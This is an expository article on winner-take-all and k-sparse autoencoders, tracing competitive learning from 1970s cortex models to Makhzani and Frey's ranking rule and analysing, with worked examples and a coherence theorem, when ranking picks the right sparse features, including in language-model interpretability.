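# Winner-take-all and competitive autoencoders, and what they show about sparse features in neural networks

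## What is a winner-take-all autoencoder, and what was it meant to solve?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, and a winner-take-all autoencoder does this using only its few most active internal elements. The term "winner-take-all" comes from the competitive learning models of the 1970s and 1980s, in which many elements responded to an input but only the strongest responder learned from it. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, at the University of Toronto, combined the two ideas in a pair of papers between 2013 and 2015. In 2024 their selection rule came back into wide use for studying the internals of language models. In both periods, researchers hoped that a network limited in this way would split its input into meaningful parts, or features, such as a pen stroke in an image of a digit or a topic in a passage of text.

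### How an autoencoder can succeed without learning anything

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an input vector $x$ (the pixel values of an image, for instance) into a hidden code $z$, a list with one number for each hidden element, or unit. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input:

$$z = f(Px + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Wz + b'$$

Here $P$ and $W$ are weight matrices, $b$ and $b'$ are constant offsets, and $f$ is a simple function applied to each entry. Because the decoder is linear, its weights are easy to read. Each column of $W$ is a pattern, called the dictionary vector of one unit, and the reconstruction is the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its unit's activity. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ over the training inputs. It needs no labels, since the input is its own target.

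Researchers want an autoencoder's code, since the reconstruction only duplicates an input they already have. The code's value depends on what prevents the network from simply copying the input. *Sparse autoencoder*, Ng's Stanford lecture notes, gives the classical example of a network with only 50 hidden units for 100-pixel images. Fifty numbers cannot hold 100 unrelated pixel values, so the reconstruction error can fall only if the network exploits regularities in the images, such as correlations between pixels. Random noise has no such regularities, so the network would compress it poorly.

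By around 2010, many researchers wanted codes with more units than inputs, called overcomplete codes. The world contains many kinds of object, but any one image shows only a few, so a long list of mostly inactive units seemed a natural way to describe an image. But an autoencoder with 200 units for 100 pixels has no bottleneck. Unit 1 can copy pixel 1, unit 2 can copy pixel 2, and so on, leaving 100 units unused. The error is then zero for every image, and even for noise, so it doesn't show whether the network has learned anything about the data. The review *Representation Learning* (2012), by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, describes this failure in general terms.

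In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) ran into this problem when they trained a convolutional autoencoder, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, on photographs of house numbers. All 16 filters turned into single-pixel filters that passed the image through unchanged. The researchers had randomly deleted 20% of the input and half of the hidden units during training, a common remedy, but this did not help, because a network with 16 copies of an image can lose half of them and still rebuild it.

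### Sparse coding and its cost

Sparse coding also allows more dictionary vectors than input dimensions. It blocks copying by limiting how many of them any one reconstruction may use. For a given dictionary $W$ and a given input $x$, the problem is

$$\min_z \; \|x - Wz\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z\|_0 \le k,$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $z$. In words: rebuild $x$ as closely as possible from at most $k$ dictionary vectors. The units with non-zero entries form the active set. There is no encoder here at all; the code is whatever solves the problem.

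Solving it is hard because it requires choosing the active set. With 1,000 dictionary vectors and $k = 25$, a size that Makhzani and Frey used for handwritten digits, there are about $5 \times 10^{49}$ possible sets. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and practitioners used approximate methods instead. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method, picks the dictionary vector that best matches the input, fits it, and then repeats the process on whatever remains until it has $k$ vectors. Other methods replace the count of active vectors with a smoother penalty and approach the answer in many small steps. All of these methods have to start again for each new input.

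Learning the dictionary takes much more computation. The algorithm finds codes for the training inputs, updates $W$, and then has to find the codes again because the dictionary has changed. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) criticised the standard updates in particular. The method of optimal directions inverts a data matrix at every step, and K-SVD updates every column of the dictionary by computing a singular value decomposition, a computationally intensive matrix factorisation. Ngiam, Koh and colleagues had published timings in *Sparse Filtering* (2011), using 10,000 colour patches. Sparse coding ran about as fast as the competing methods on patches of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 pixels, but failed to converge within three hours at 32 by 32 pixels.

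An encoder computes the code for a new input in a single pass, so no search is needed. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, because the network learns to predict codes once, in training, and each later prediction takes little computation. Other groups had already trained encoders to predict sparse codes before 2013, but Makhzani and Frey point out that the dictionary for those codes had to be supplied separately. An encoder does not by itself make training fast. In the timings of Ngiam and colleagues, the sparse autoencoder also failed to converge on the largest patches. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the encoder may also return a code that is not the solution of the sparse coding problem.

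### Two ways for a code to be sparse

The word "sparse" covers two properties that are easy to run together. Ngiam and colleagues separate them with a table of activities in which each row is a unit and each column is an input. Population sparsity means that each column has few non-zero entries: few units are active for any one input. Lifetime sparsity means that each row has few non-zero entries: any one unit is active for few inputs. A code can have either without the other, as two small codes for four units and four inputs make plain:

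$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Code $A$ has population sparsity, with one active unit per input. But the same unit is active every time, so the code lacks lifetime sparsity and can't be used to tell the inputs apart. Code $B$ has lifetime sparsity, because each unit is active for one input in four. It lacks population sparsity, because the first input activates every unit and the other three activate none.

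Both tables contain four ones, so the average number of active units per input is the same, but the ones are spread differently. Ngiam and colleagues therefore also ask for high dispersal, which means that all units are about equally active over the whole dataset. They argue that population sparsity and high dispersal together produce lifetime sparsity, because population sparsity requires many zeros in the table and high dispersal spreads them evenly over the rows, so every row has many. Lopsided codes occur in practice. In principal component analysis, which summarises data by its main directions of variation, the leading components are active for almost every input.

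### Sparsity by penalty

Before 2013 the usual way to make an autoencoder sparse was to add a penalty to the reconstruction error and let training find a compromise. The L1 penalty, which sparse coding also uses in place of the hard count, adds up the absolute activities:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls the strength of the L1 penalty, which drives many activities to zero and lowers the rest. If an input is exactly $a$ times a single dictionary vector of length one, the right activity is $a$, but the minimum of $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ lies at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the activity is 0.8 instead of 1. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the general point that activities under an L1 penalty systematically understate how strongly a feature is present. The dictionary vectors also need a fixed length,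 because halving every activity and doubling every dictionary vector would otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Representation Learning* reports that few papers on sparse autoencoders used the L1 penalty at the time, despite its role in sparse coding.

Many used a penalty on each unit's average activity. In the version that Ng taught, the hidden units are sigmoid units, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. Let $\hat{\rho}_j$ be the average output of unit $j$ over the training set, and let $\rho$ be a small target such as 0.05. The penalty is

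$$\beta \sum_j \left[ \rho \log \frac{\rho}{\hat{\rho}_j} + (1-\rho) \log \frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat{\rho}_j} \right]$$

with a weight $\beta$. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the average equals the target and grows without bound as the average approaches 0 or 1. The method did work. Ng trained 100 such units on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels, and they became detectors for edges at different positions and angles.

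Makhzani and Frey objected to it on two grounds. One is that it is awkward to use. According to their winner-take-all paper, it works only for certain targets, and a good weight is often very hard to find. It also fits poorly with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU's average activity can exceed 1, and the formula then requires the logarithm of a negative number. Ngiam and colleagues made a similar practical complaint, counting four settings to tune in a sparse autoencoder, compared with three in sparse coding and one in their own method.

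The other complaint, from the k-sparse paper, is more fundamental. Penalizing average activity over the dataset limits each unit's lifetime activity, but it does not guarantee a sparse code for each input. Code $B$ above is an extreme example, because with a target of 0.25 its KL penalty is exactly zero, although one input activates every unit. (The reconstruction error would count against $B$, since three inputs get no code, but milder imbalances of the same kind could remain.) A sigmoid unit that outputs about 0.05 for every input also meets a target of 0.05 without ever switching off. Users of the penalty knew about this limitation. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for low-level Local Image Descriptors* (2013), which applies the penalty to a related kind of network, refers only to "the hope" that sparse codes for single inputs will follow.

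The complaint is logically sound, but it is less clear how much the gap mattered in practice, because Makhzani and Frey's comparisons on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, do not include an autoencoder trained with the KL penalty.

### Sparsity by ranking

Their alternative drops the penalty. It computes the activities, keeps the largest ones, sets the rest to zero, and reconstructs the input from what is left. Suppose five units have activities 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule keeps two. The code becomes 0.9, 0, 0.7, 0, 0, and the reconstruction is 0.9 times the first dictionary vector plus 0.7 times the third, plus the constant offset. Training then sends the error signal back through those two units only, adjusting their weights to reconstruct this input better. The other three units get no update from this input.

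The rule's guarantee depends on which activities compete. In the k-sparse autoencoder, the units compete with one another for each input, so each input has at most $k$ active units, which guarantees population sparsity. In the later winner-take-all autoencoder, each unit's activities compete across a batch of inputs, which enforces lifetime sparsity instead. In both, the user sets the sparsity level directly and has no penalty weight to balance against the reconstruction error. The winners also keep their full values, whereas an L1 penalty would shrink them. The method also takes little computation, since Makhzani and Frey needed only matrix multiplication and sorting to learn the dictionary and encode new inputs.

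Somebody still has to choose $k$ under this rule, and units that never win don't learn. Even so, the keep-the-largest function is the most popular choice in current sparse autoencoders, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which credits it to Makhzani and Frey.

Ranking stops the network from copying the image by switching on one unit per pixel, but the winning units need not correspond to anything in particular. For example, suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional inputs contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The input $(2, 1)$ is twice the first vector plus the second, but it is also the first plus $\sqrt{2}$ times the third. Both codes use two units and have zero error, so neither the error nor the number of active units can show which pair produced the input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* makes this point for sparse codes in general,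 and learning the dictionary along with the codes makes the ambiguity worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar caution for networks trained on the activity of other networks. Researchers can choose the number of active units directly, but matching those units to features of the studied model takes further evaluation.

Researchers have offered several kinds of evidence that the units match real features of the data: the units reconstruct the input well, they help a classifier, or a person can name what activates them. But a unit could pass any of these tests and still be a by-product of the dictionary's size, the choice of $k$ or the way the units compete. The tests therefore leave open what the few units that stay active after the ranking have learned.

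## How did competing units learn features before autoencoders?

Makhzani and Frey's practice of training only the winning units goes back to models of the visual cortex from the 1970s. Those competitive learning models had no decoder to reconstruct the input. Training moved the weights of the unit that responded most strongly slightly towards the input, and researchers asked whether a network could develop feature detectors this way, without supervision.

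### Cells that came to prefer one orientation

Many neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to bars of light at one angle, and neighbouring neurons tend to prefer similar angles. In the early 1970s, the only proposed explanation was that genes specify the wiring. Von der Malsburg (1973) used a simulation in *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex* to propose that the cells could learn their preferences instead. He connected 19 input fibres, representing a small patch of retina, to 169 excitatory cells with random strengths. An active cell excited its immediate neighbours and, through a second sheet of 169 inhibitory cells, suppressed cells slightly further away. The stimuli were nine bars at different angles, each switching on seven fibres.

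After each stimulus, the connection from fibre $i$ to cell $k$ grew by $h A_i E_k$, where $A_i$ is the fibre's activity, $E_k$ is the cell's output and $h$ is a small constant. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when both of its ends are active together. Under this rule alone, connections would grow forever, so von der Malsburg rescaled the connections into each cell to keep their total constant. When one connection gained strength, the others therefore lost it.

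Over 100 rounds of training, the number of cells that responded to a single range of neighbouring angles rose from 87 to 147 out of 169, and the number that responded to several separate ranges fell from 70 to one. So about half the cells already had a single preferred range when the network was randomly wired, although their preferences were often weak. Learning sharpened these preferences and removed the stray ones. The competition was looser than winner-take-all, because small clusters of cells fired together. Learning did not change the inhibitory connections.

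The fibres had no built-in spatial order, so in the model a bar was just a set of seven fibres that became active together, and two bars were similar if their sets overlapped. This dependence on overlap mattered a great deal in later work.

### One winner and its update

David Rumelhart and David Zipser reduced the idea to its simplest form in 1985. In their version, units belong to pools, and each pool has exactly one winner for each input. The winner outputs 1 and the rest output 0. Every unit has positive weights that sum to 1. If $x$ is an input of zeros and ones with $n$ ones in it, unit $j$ has the score $w_j \cdot x$, and the winner's weights change by

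$$\Delta w_j = g\left(\frac{x}{n} - w_j\right),$$

where $g$ is the learning rate. The losers' weights stay as they are.

For example, if two units have weights $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4)$, the input $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ gives them scores of 0.7 and 0.3, so the first unit wins. With $g = 0.2$, its weights move a fifth of the way towards $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ and become $(0.42, 0.34, 0.16, 0.08)$. They still sum to 1, and the unit would now score 0.76 on the same input. It is now more likely to win inputs like this one and a little less likely to win inputs that use the last two lines.

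This is close to k-means clustering, a standard method that divides data into a chosen number of groups and represents each group by its average. K-means alternates between assigning every data point to the nearest average and recomputing the averages. Competitive learning does both steps for one input at a time. To see why the highest score picks out the nearest unit, expand the squared distance:

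$$\|x - w_j\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\, w_j \cdot x + \|w_j\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every unit. If all the weight vectors have the same length, the last term is too, so the unit with the largest score is the one nearest to the input. Moving the winner's weights by $g(x - w_j)$ is a gradient step that reduces this distance. If a unit uses $g = 1/m$ on its $m$-th win, its weights are exactly the average of all the inputs it has won. With a fixed $g$, they are a running average in which recent inputs count more.

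Rumelhart and Zipser's version matches k-means only approximately, because weight vectors whose entries sum to 1 can have different lengths. For example, a unit with weights $(1, 0, 0)$ scores 1 on the input $(1, 1, 0)$ and beats a unit with weights $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, which scores 0.8, even though the second unit's weights are much closer to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, the input scaled to sum to 1.

The groups may also never settle. Stephen Grossberg had proved in 1976, for a very similar model, that the assignments become stable if the inputs are sparse enough or there are enough units. Otherwise, an input can keep passing from one unit to another. In *Competitive Learning* (1987), Grossberg argued that every model in Rumelhart and Zipser's article has this instability and needs additional mechanisms to prevent it. Rumelhart and Zipser acknowledged the problem and worked mostly with data that had no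 perfectly stable grouping.

### What the winners learned about letters and lines

In their letter experiments, they drew pairs of letters on a grid of 7 by 14 points and trained a pool of units on the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB. To prevent some units from never winning, they let losing units learn slightly or adjusted their thresholds. With two units in the pool, each learned to detect one letter in one position. In some runs, one unit won AA and AB while the other won BA and BB. In other runs, the units divided the pairs by their second letter. With four units, each learned one whole pair.

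A set of eight letter pairs gave a sharper result. The first letter was A or B and the second was A, B, C or D. A pool of two units always divided the pairs by the first letter, and a pool of four always divided them by the second. Both divisions are present in the data, but the size of the pool determined which one the network found. Someone who looked only at the four-unit network would see a detector for each second letter and no sign that the first letter varied.

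Rumelhart and Zipser presented the six horizontal and six vertical lines of a 6 by 6 grid to a pool of two units, hoping that one unit would learn each orientation. Instead, each unit typically responded to three horizontal lines and three vertical ones. The only measure of similarity available to the units was the number of points two lines shared. A horizontal line shares one point with every vertical line and none with any other horizontal line, so by this measure it is more similar to the vertical lines.

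The researchers got the division they wanted by using four units and adding a second grid, on which a fixed line showed the correct orientation. Two units then split the vertical lines between them and the other two split the horizontal ones, and they continued to do so after the researchers removed the second grid. But the second grid had supplied a teaching signal. Without it, the units grouped inputs that overlapped, and these groups may or may not match the features a person has in mind.

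### From a single label to several parts

A pool with one winner assigns each input to exactly one group. Its output is a category label that omits how strongly the unit responded and what else the input contained. This works well for data that fall into separate kinds, but poorly for combinations. If an image can contain any subset of 16 bars, a single pool would need $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ units to tell all the subsets apart, and the unit for "bars 1 and 2" would learn nothing from an image of bars 1 and 3. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, argue that a population of neurons needs both a code with one neuron representing an input and a code with several neurons representing it together.

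Rumelhart and Zipser suggested using several pools, each with its own winner, to produce several labels, but noted that nothing in the basic rule stops two pools from learning the same feature. In *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning*, Mozer dealt with this duplication by running the pools in sequence. After the first pool chose a winner, he subtracted that unit's weights from the input and passed the remainder to the next pool, so later winners represented what the earlier ones had left.

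Peter Földiák's network of 1990 let several units in one layer win at the same time. Its units respond to the input and also inhibit one another. The activity settles over many small steps, after which each unit outputs $y_i = 1$ or $y_i = 0$. The network then applies three learning rules:

$$\Delta q_{ij} = \beta\, y_i (x_j - q_{ij}), \qquad \Delta v_{ij} = -\alpha\,(y_i y_j - p^2), \qquad \Delta t_i = \gamma\,(y_i - p).$$

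Here $q_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$, $v_{ij}$ is the connection between units $i$ and $j$, $t_i$ is the unit's threshold, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learning rates. Each unit should be active for a fraction $p$ of the inputs.

The rule for $q$ is Hebbian and applies the competitive update to every active unit. The rule for $v$ is anti-Hebbian, so when two units are active together, the connection between them becomes more negative. The network does not allow positive values, so these connections can only inhibit. Two independent units that are each active with probability $p$ would be active together with probability $p^2$, and the inhibition grows whenever they are active together more often than that. The threshold rule makes a unit harder to activate if it fires too often and easier if it fires too rarely, which controls lifetime sparsity directly. Population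 sparsity follows only on average, because nothing fixes the number of active units for a particular input.

Földiák tested the network on 8-by-8-pixel images. Each of the eight horizontal and eight vertical bars appeared independently with probability 1/8, so an image contained two bars on average. The network saw only these images, without the teaching input that Rumelhart and Zipser had needed for their lines. He gave the network 16 units and set $p = 1/8$. After training, each unit responded to one bar, and the active units together identified the bars in the image.

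Mutual inhibition and adjustable thresholds remove the duplicates. Suppose two units both respond to the top bar. They are active together on one image in eight, far more often than the one in 64 expected of independent units, so their inhibition of each other grows until one silences the other. Because the silenced unit now fires too rarely, its threshold falls until it begins to respond to other images, and it can then learn a bar that no unit represents.

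The bars test is useful for checking whether learned features are real, because the experimenter made the images and knows which features they contain. Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009), in *A robust biologically plausible implementation of ICA-like learning*, still used it almost two decades later, calling it a classical task for nonlinear independent component analysis, the recovery of independent causes from their mixture. (The mixture is nonlinear because a pixel where two bars cross is no brighter than the rest of the bars.) Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) trace a line of sparse coding networks back to Földiák and say that these networks share learned inhibition that removes correlations between units. But Földiák's own test was favourable, because the number of units equalled the number of bars and $p$ equalled the frequency of each bar. With natural images, nobody knows either number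 in advance.

### How far local competition goes

All these rules are local, meaning that a connection changes according to the activity at its two ends and perhaps a little information about the competition. Backpropagation, the standard way to train deep networks, carries an error signal from the output back through every layer. Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield tested how much performance is lost without it in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units* (2019). For each image, their method ranks the hidden units by how strongly the image drives them. The top unit's weights move towards the image, the weights of a unit a few places lower move slightly away from it, and the other units' weights do not change. Pushing the near-winner away helps keep the units different from one another. The hidden layer learns without labels. Krotov and Hopfield then fixed its weights and trained a classifier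 on its outputs.

On MNIST, a classifier using 2,000 hidden units trained by competition misclassified 1.46% of the test digits, against about 1.5% for a network of the same shape trained entirely by backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, competitive training gave about 51% accuracy, against about 55% for backpropagation. Neither CIFAR-10 result is strong, since convolutional networks had passed 95% years earlier. These scores also measure only how useful the hidden layer is to a classifier, and a layer can be useful without any one unit corresponding to a part of the image.

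These rules have a more basic weakness when an input has several parts. Suppose two active units in Földiák's network have weights $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and the input is $(1, 1, 0)$. Together the units describe the input perfectly, but the Hebbian rule compares each unit with the whole input, so it pulls each unit's weights towards the other unit's pixel. Averaging over many images reduces this error but doesn't remove it. A perfect detector for one of Földiák's bars would end up with weights of 1 on its own bar and about 0.23 on every other pixel, which is how often other bars light those pixels.

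The problem does not arise with a single winner, because the distance between the input and the winner's weights is already a reconstruction error. With several winners, the error is the input minus the sum of their contributions. In the example that error is zero, so neither unit should change. If the input were $(1, 1, 1)$, the error would be $(0, 0, 1)$, and both units would increase only their weights for the third pixel. Neither Földiák's network nor Krotov and Hopfield's computes this shared error, whereas an autoencoder computes it for every training input.

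## How does a k-sparse autoencoder choose its winners, and when are they the right ones?

The k-sparse autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013 trains its winners on this shared error. But it chooses them by ranking alone, which can pick the wrong units when dictionary vectors overlap. The paper includes a theorem on how small the overlap must be to guarantee that ranking picks the right ones.

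### One training step

The encoder and decoder share one weight matrix $W$, an arrangement called tied weights. The columns of $W$ are the decoder's dictionary vectors, and the encoder uses $W^\top$ to compute the scores $z = W^\top x + b$. A unit therefore scores highly when the input contains a lot of its dictionary vector.

After keeping the $k$ largest scores and reconstructing the input from them, the network back-propagates the squared error through the winners only, treating the set of winners as fixed. Working out the gradient gives the change in the weights of a winning unit $i$, with learning rate $\eta$:

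$$\Delta w_i = \eta\left[\, z_i\,(x - \hat{x}) + \big(w_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big)\, x \,\right]$$

The first term comes from the decoder and adds to the unit's dictionary vector some of what the winners together failed to reconstruct. The second comes from the encoder and raises the unit's score for this input if a larger activation would have reduced the error. In the earlier example of two units and the input $(1,1,1)$, the second term is zero, so each unit changes only its third weight.

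The units have no ReLU or sigmoid, so selecting the winners is the only non-linear operation. All inputs with the same winners pass through the same linear map, and a different set of winners gives a different map. Without the selection, there would be a single linear map, which could copy its input. Makhzani and Frey kept the design this simple to see what sparsity did by itself, because other methods of the time combined it with special activation functions, random sampling and penalties.

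Keeping the $k$ largest scores is like applying a threshold that changes with each input so that exactly $k$ units pass. If fewer than $k$ scores are positive, a negative one can win. When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), they added a ReLU to rule this out. The ReLU made no visible difference to their training curves, because the $k$ largest scores were almost always positive.

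### From sparse coding to a single ranking

The method is a shortened version of a sparse coding algorithm called iterative thresholding with inversion (ITI). ITI takes a fixed dictionary, starts from $z = 0$ and repeats two steps:

$$\Gamma \leftarrow \operatorname{supp}_k\!\big(z + W^\top (x - Wz)\big), \qquad z_\Gamma \leftarrow (W_\Gamma^\top W_\Gamma)^{-1} W_\Gamma^\top x$$

Here $\operatorname{supp}_k$ returns the positions of the $k$ largest entries, and $W_\Gamma$ contains only the dictionary vectors at those positions. The first step estimates the active set. The second step, the inversion, finds the values on that set that best fit the input and sets all other entries of $z$ to zero. In the first round, the estimate is the positions of the $k$ largest entries of $W^\top x$. Later rounds also use the part of the input that the current code does not reconstruct, so they can correct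 a bad first estimate.

For example, suppose the dictionary vectors are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and roughly $(0.4, 0, 0.92)$, and the input is the first plus 0.3 times the second, or $(1, 0.3, 0)$. The three scores are 1, 0.3 and 0.4. With $k = 2$, the first round picks units 1 and 3, although unit 3's vector is not part of the input and scores well only because it overlaps with unit 1's. The inversion then gives unit 1 the value 1 and unit 3 the value 0, which leaves $(0, 0.3, 0)$ unexplained. In the second round the entries are 1, 0.3 and 0, so the algorithm correctly picks units 1 and 2.

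The k-sparse autoencoder stops after the first estimate. Makhzani and Frey argue that this works because training can adapt the dictionary until one round is enough. They also replace the exact inversion, which requires too much computation, with a single gradient step towards it. That step also updates the dictionary, so the values and the dictionary vectors change together while only the active set stays fixed. Conventional sparse coding holds the whole code fixed while it improves the dictionary.

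Gao and colleagues measured what is lost by skipping the inversion. They ran a trained encoder, froze its active set and optimised only the non-zero values. The reconstruction error fell noticeably, so the encoder's values were not the best ones for its winners. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) likewise reports that, on synthetic data with known true codes, solving for each input's code separately with the same dictionary brings the coefficients closer to the true ones. But refitting the values on a frozen active set cannot correct a wrong choice of winners, so unit 2 in the example above would stay at zero.

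### When the largest scores are the right ones

Theorem 3.1 of the k-sparse paper gives a condition under which the first estimate is already correct. Suppose that the input is exactly $x = Wz$, where $z$ has $k$ positive entries $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge \dots \ge z_k$ and zeros elsewhere, and that every dictionary vector has length one. The coherence $\mu$ of the dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different dictionary vectors. If

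$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1},$$

then the $k$ largest entries of $W^\top x$ belong to exactly the $k$ units that made the input.

The proof takes a few lines. The score of unit $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, z_j.$$

The sum, which is the interference from the other active units, has at most $k$ non-zero terms, each no larger than $\mu z_1$ in size. An active unit therefore scores at least $z_k - k\mu z_1$, while an inactive unit, for which $z_i = 0$, scores at most $k\mu z_1$. Every active unit scores at least as high as every inactive one if $z_k - k\mu z_1 \ge k\mu z_1$, which rearranges to the condition in the theorem.

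With three active units and coefficients 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the coherence must be at most $0.6 / (2 \times 3 \times 1.0) = 0.1$. At that coherence, the weakest active unit scores at least $0.6 - 0.1 \times 1.8 = 0.42$ and an inactive unit scores at most $0.1 \times 2.4 = 0.24$, a margin of at least 0.18. But if the third coefficient is 0.1, the limit falls to about 0.017, so a faint feature can easily lose its place to a unit that overlaps with a strong one.

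This sensitivity to weak coefficients comes from stopping after one round. Maleki's *Coherence Analysis of Iterative Thresholding Algorithms* (2009) studies close relatives of ITI that avoid exact inversion, and proves that their first step is guaranteed to find only the largest coefficient, while later steps add the others one after another. For the version that keeps winners at full value, this requires $k\mu < 1/3.1$. The guarantee still holds when the coefficients are widely spread, but the number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the ratio between neighbouring coefficients. Orthogonal matching pursuit (the greedy method) and L1-norm minimisation have a guarantee that doesn't depend on the spread. Both succeed whenever $k \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, which allows a coherence of up to 0.2 for three active units.

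*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses nearly the same condition to judge a dictionary separately from the encoder trained with it. Judging them separately is useful because a one-pass encoder can miss the right code even when the dictionary is good enough to determine it.

### How much overlap a dictionary must have

A dictionary with more vectors than dimensions cannot have all of them perpendicular, so its coherence has a floor. The usual one is the Welch bound, which *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing* (2011) gives for $N$ vectors of length one in $M$ dimensions as

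$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{N - M}{M(N-1)}}.$$

The bound comes from the table of all inner products, $W^\top W$. The $N$ entries on its diagonal are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $N$. At most $M$ of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least $N^2/M$. The squares of all the table's entries have the same sum, which is at most $N + N(N-1)\mu^2$. Combining these limits and solving for $\mu$ gives the bound. According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), only dictionaries in which every pair of vectors overlaps by the same amount reach it.

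The table compares this floor with Makhzani and Frey's theorem, a comparison they do not make. The figures are calculated from the two formulas, not taken from any paper. The last column assumes that all active coefficients are equal, which is the easiest case for the theorem.

| Units | Dimensions | $k$ | Lowest possible coherence | Highest coherence the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 784 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.050 |
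| 1,000 | 784 | 25 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 784 | 40 | 0.017 | 0.0125 |
| 32,768 | 768 | 32 | 0.036 | 0.016 |

The first three rows use Makhzani and Frey's sizes for MNIST. At $k = 40$ no dictionary can satisfy the condition. At $k = 25$ a dictionary can satisfy it, but only if its geometry is close to ideal and the weakest active coefficient is at least 83% of the strongest. Real pen strokes are unlikely to meet either requirement. The last row combines sizes from separate experiments by Gao and colleagues to represent a modest sparse autoencoder on a small language model. For that row, the guarantee cannot apply at any $k$ above 14.

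The winners may still be right where the table shows no guarantee, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof also assumes the worst case, in which every interfering term has its maximum size and acts in the harmful direction. If the overlaps have mixed signs, the terms partly cancel. Twenty-five terms of 0.017 can add up to 0.42 at worst, but with random signs their sum is typically about 0.08 in magnitude.

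*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) proves this intuition correct when the coefficients don't vary too widely and the active set is random enough. Under these conditions, a simple threshold finds the true set with high probability, even when $k$ grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) proves a similar result for a layer of ReLU units whose weights are close to the true dictionary vectors.

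Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) followed Makhzani and Frey with *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, which bounds the error of the whole recovered code. They too found that an encoder recovers the code best when the dictionary vectors have length one and overlap little, and that recovery improves as the code gets sparser. In their analysis, if the encoder's offset $b$ subtracts the score that the average input would produce, it removes the constant part of the interference and leaves only the part that varies from input to input.

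But all of these results require the active units to be chosen more or less at random, and Arpit and colleagues assume that the units are independent. The strokes of a handwritten 7 nearly always appear together, so the units that represent them are not independent, and there is no reason to expect the interference between them to average out. The probabilistic theorems explain how one-pass selection could work far outside the conditions of Theorem 3.1, but they don't show that it does so on images.

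An experiment with known features shows why the dictionary and the winners need separate checks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature vectors in 100 dimensions and mixed about 20 of them into each input. The coherence of these vectors is at least 0.098, above the 0.025 that the theorem would need. When all the features were equally common, an autoencoder with the keep-the-largest rule still recovered 99.9% of them as dictionary vectors.

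That figure doesn't measure how often the right units won, and a rough calculation suggests they often would not. Two random vectors in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so with 20 features active, the scores of inactive units scatter around zero with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, while active units score about 1. Of the almost 3,200 inactive units, around 60 would score above 1 by chance, so even an encoder whose weights were the true features would get only about a third of its 20 winners right.

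### Does a low error show that the winners are right?

Makhzani and Frey thought that training would make the dictionary as incoherent as their theorem requires. They argue that as the reconstruction error goes to zero, the dictionary comes to satisfy $x \approx Wz$. In their view, the ranking has then found the active set of $z$, so the dictionary must be incoherent enough.

The argument is circular because the ranking itself produced $z$, so it would find the active set of $z$ with any dictionary. The theorem is about a different code, the one that generated the input. It also shows only that low coherence leads to correct winners, not the reverse. Gao and colleagues mention a case where the inference fails. An infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ can reconstruct everything perfectly by having a dictionary vector in every direction, but its coherence is as high as possible and its units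 carry no information about the structure of the data.

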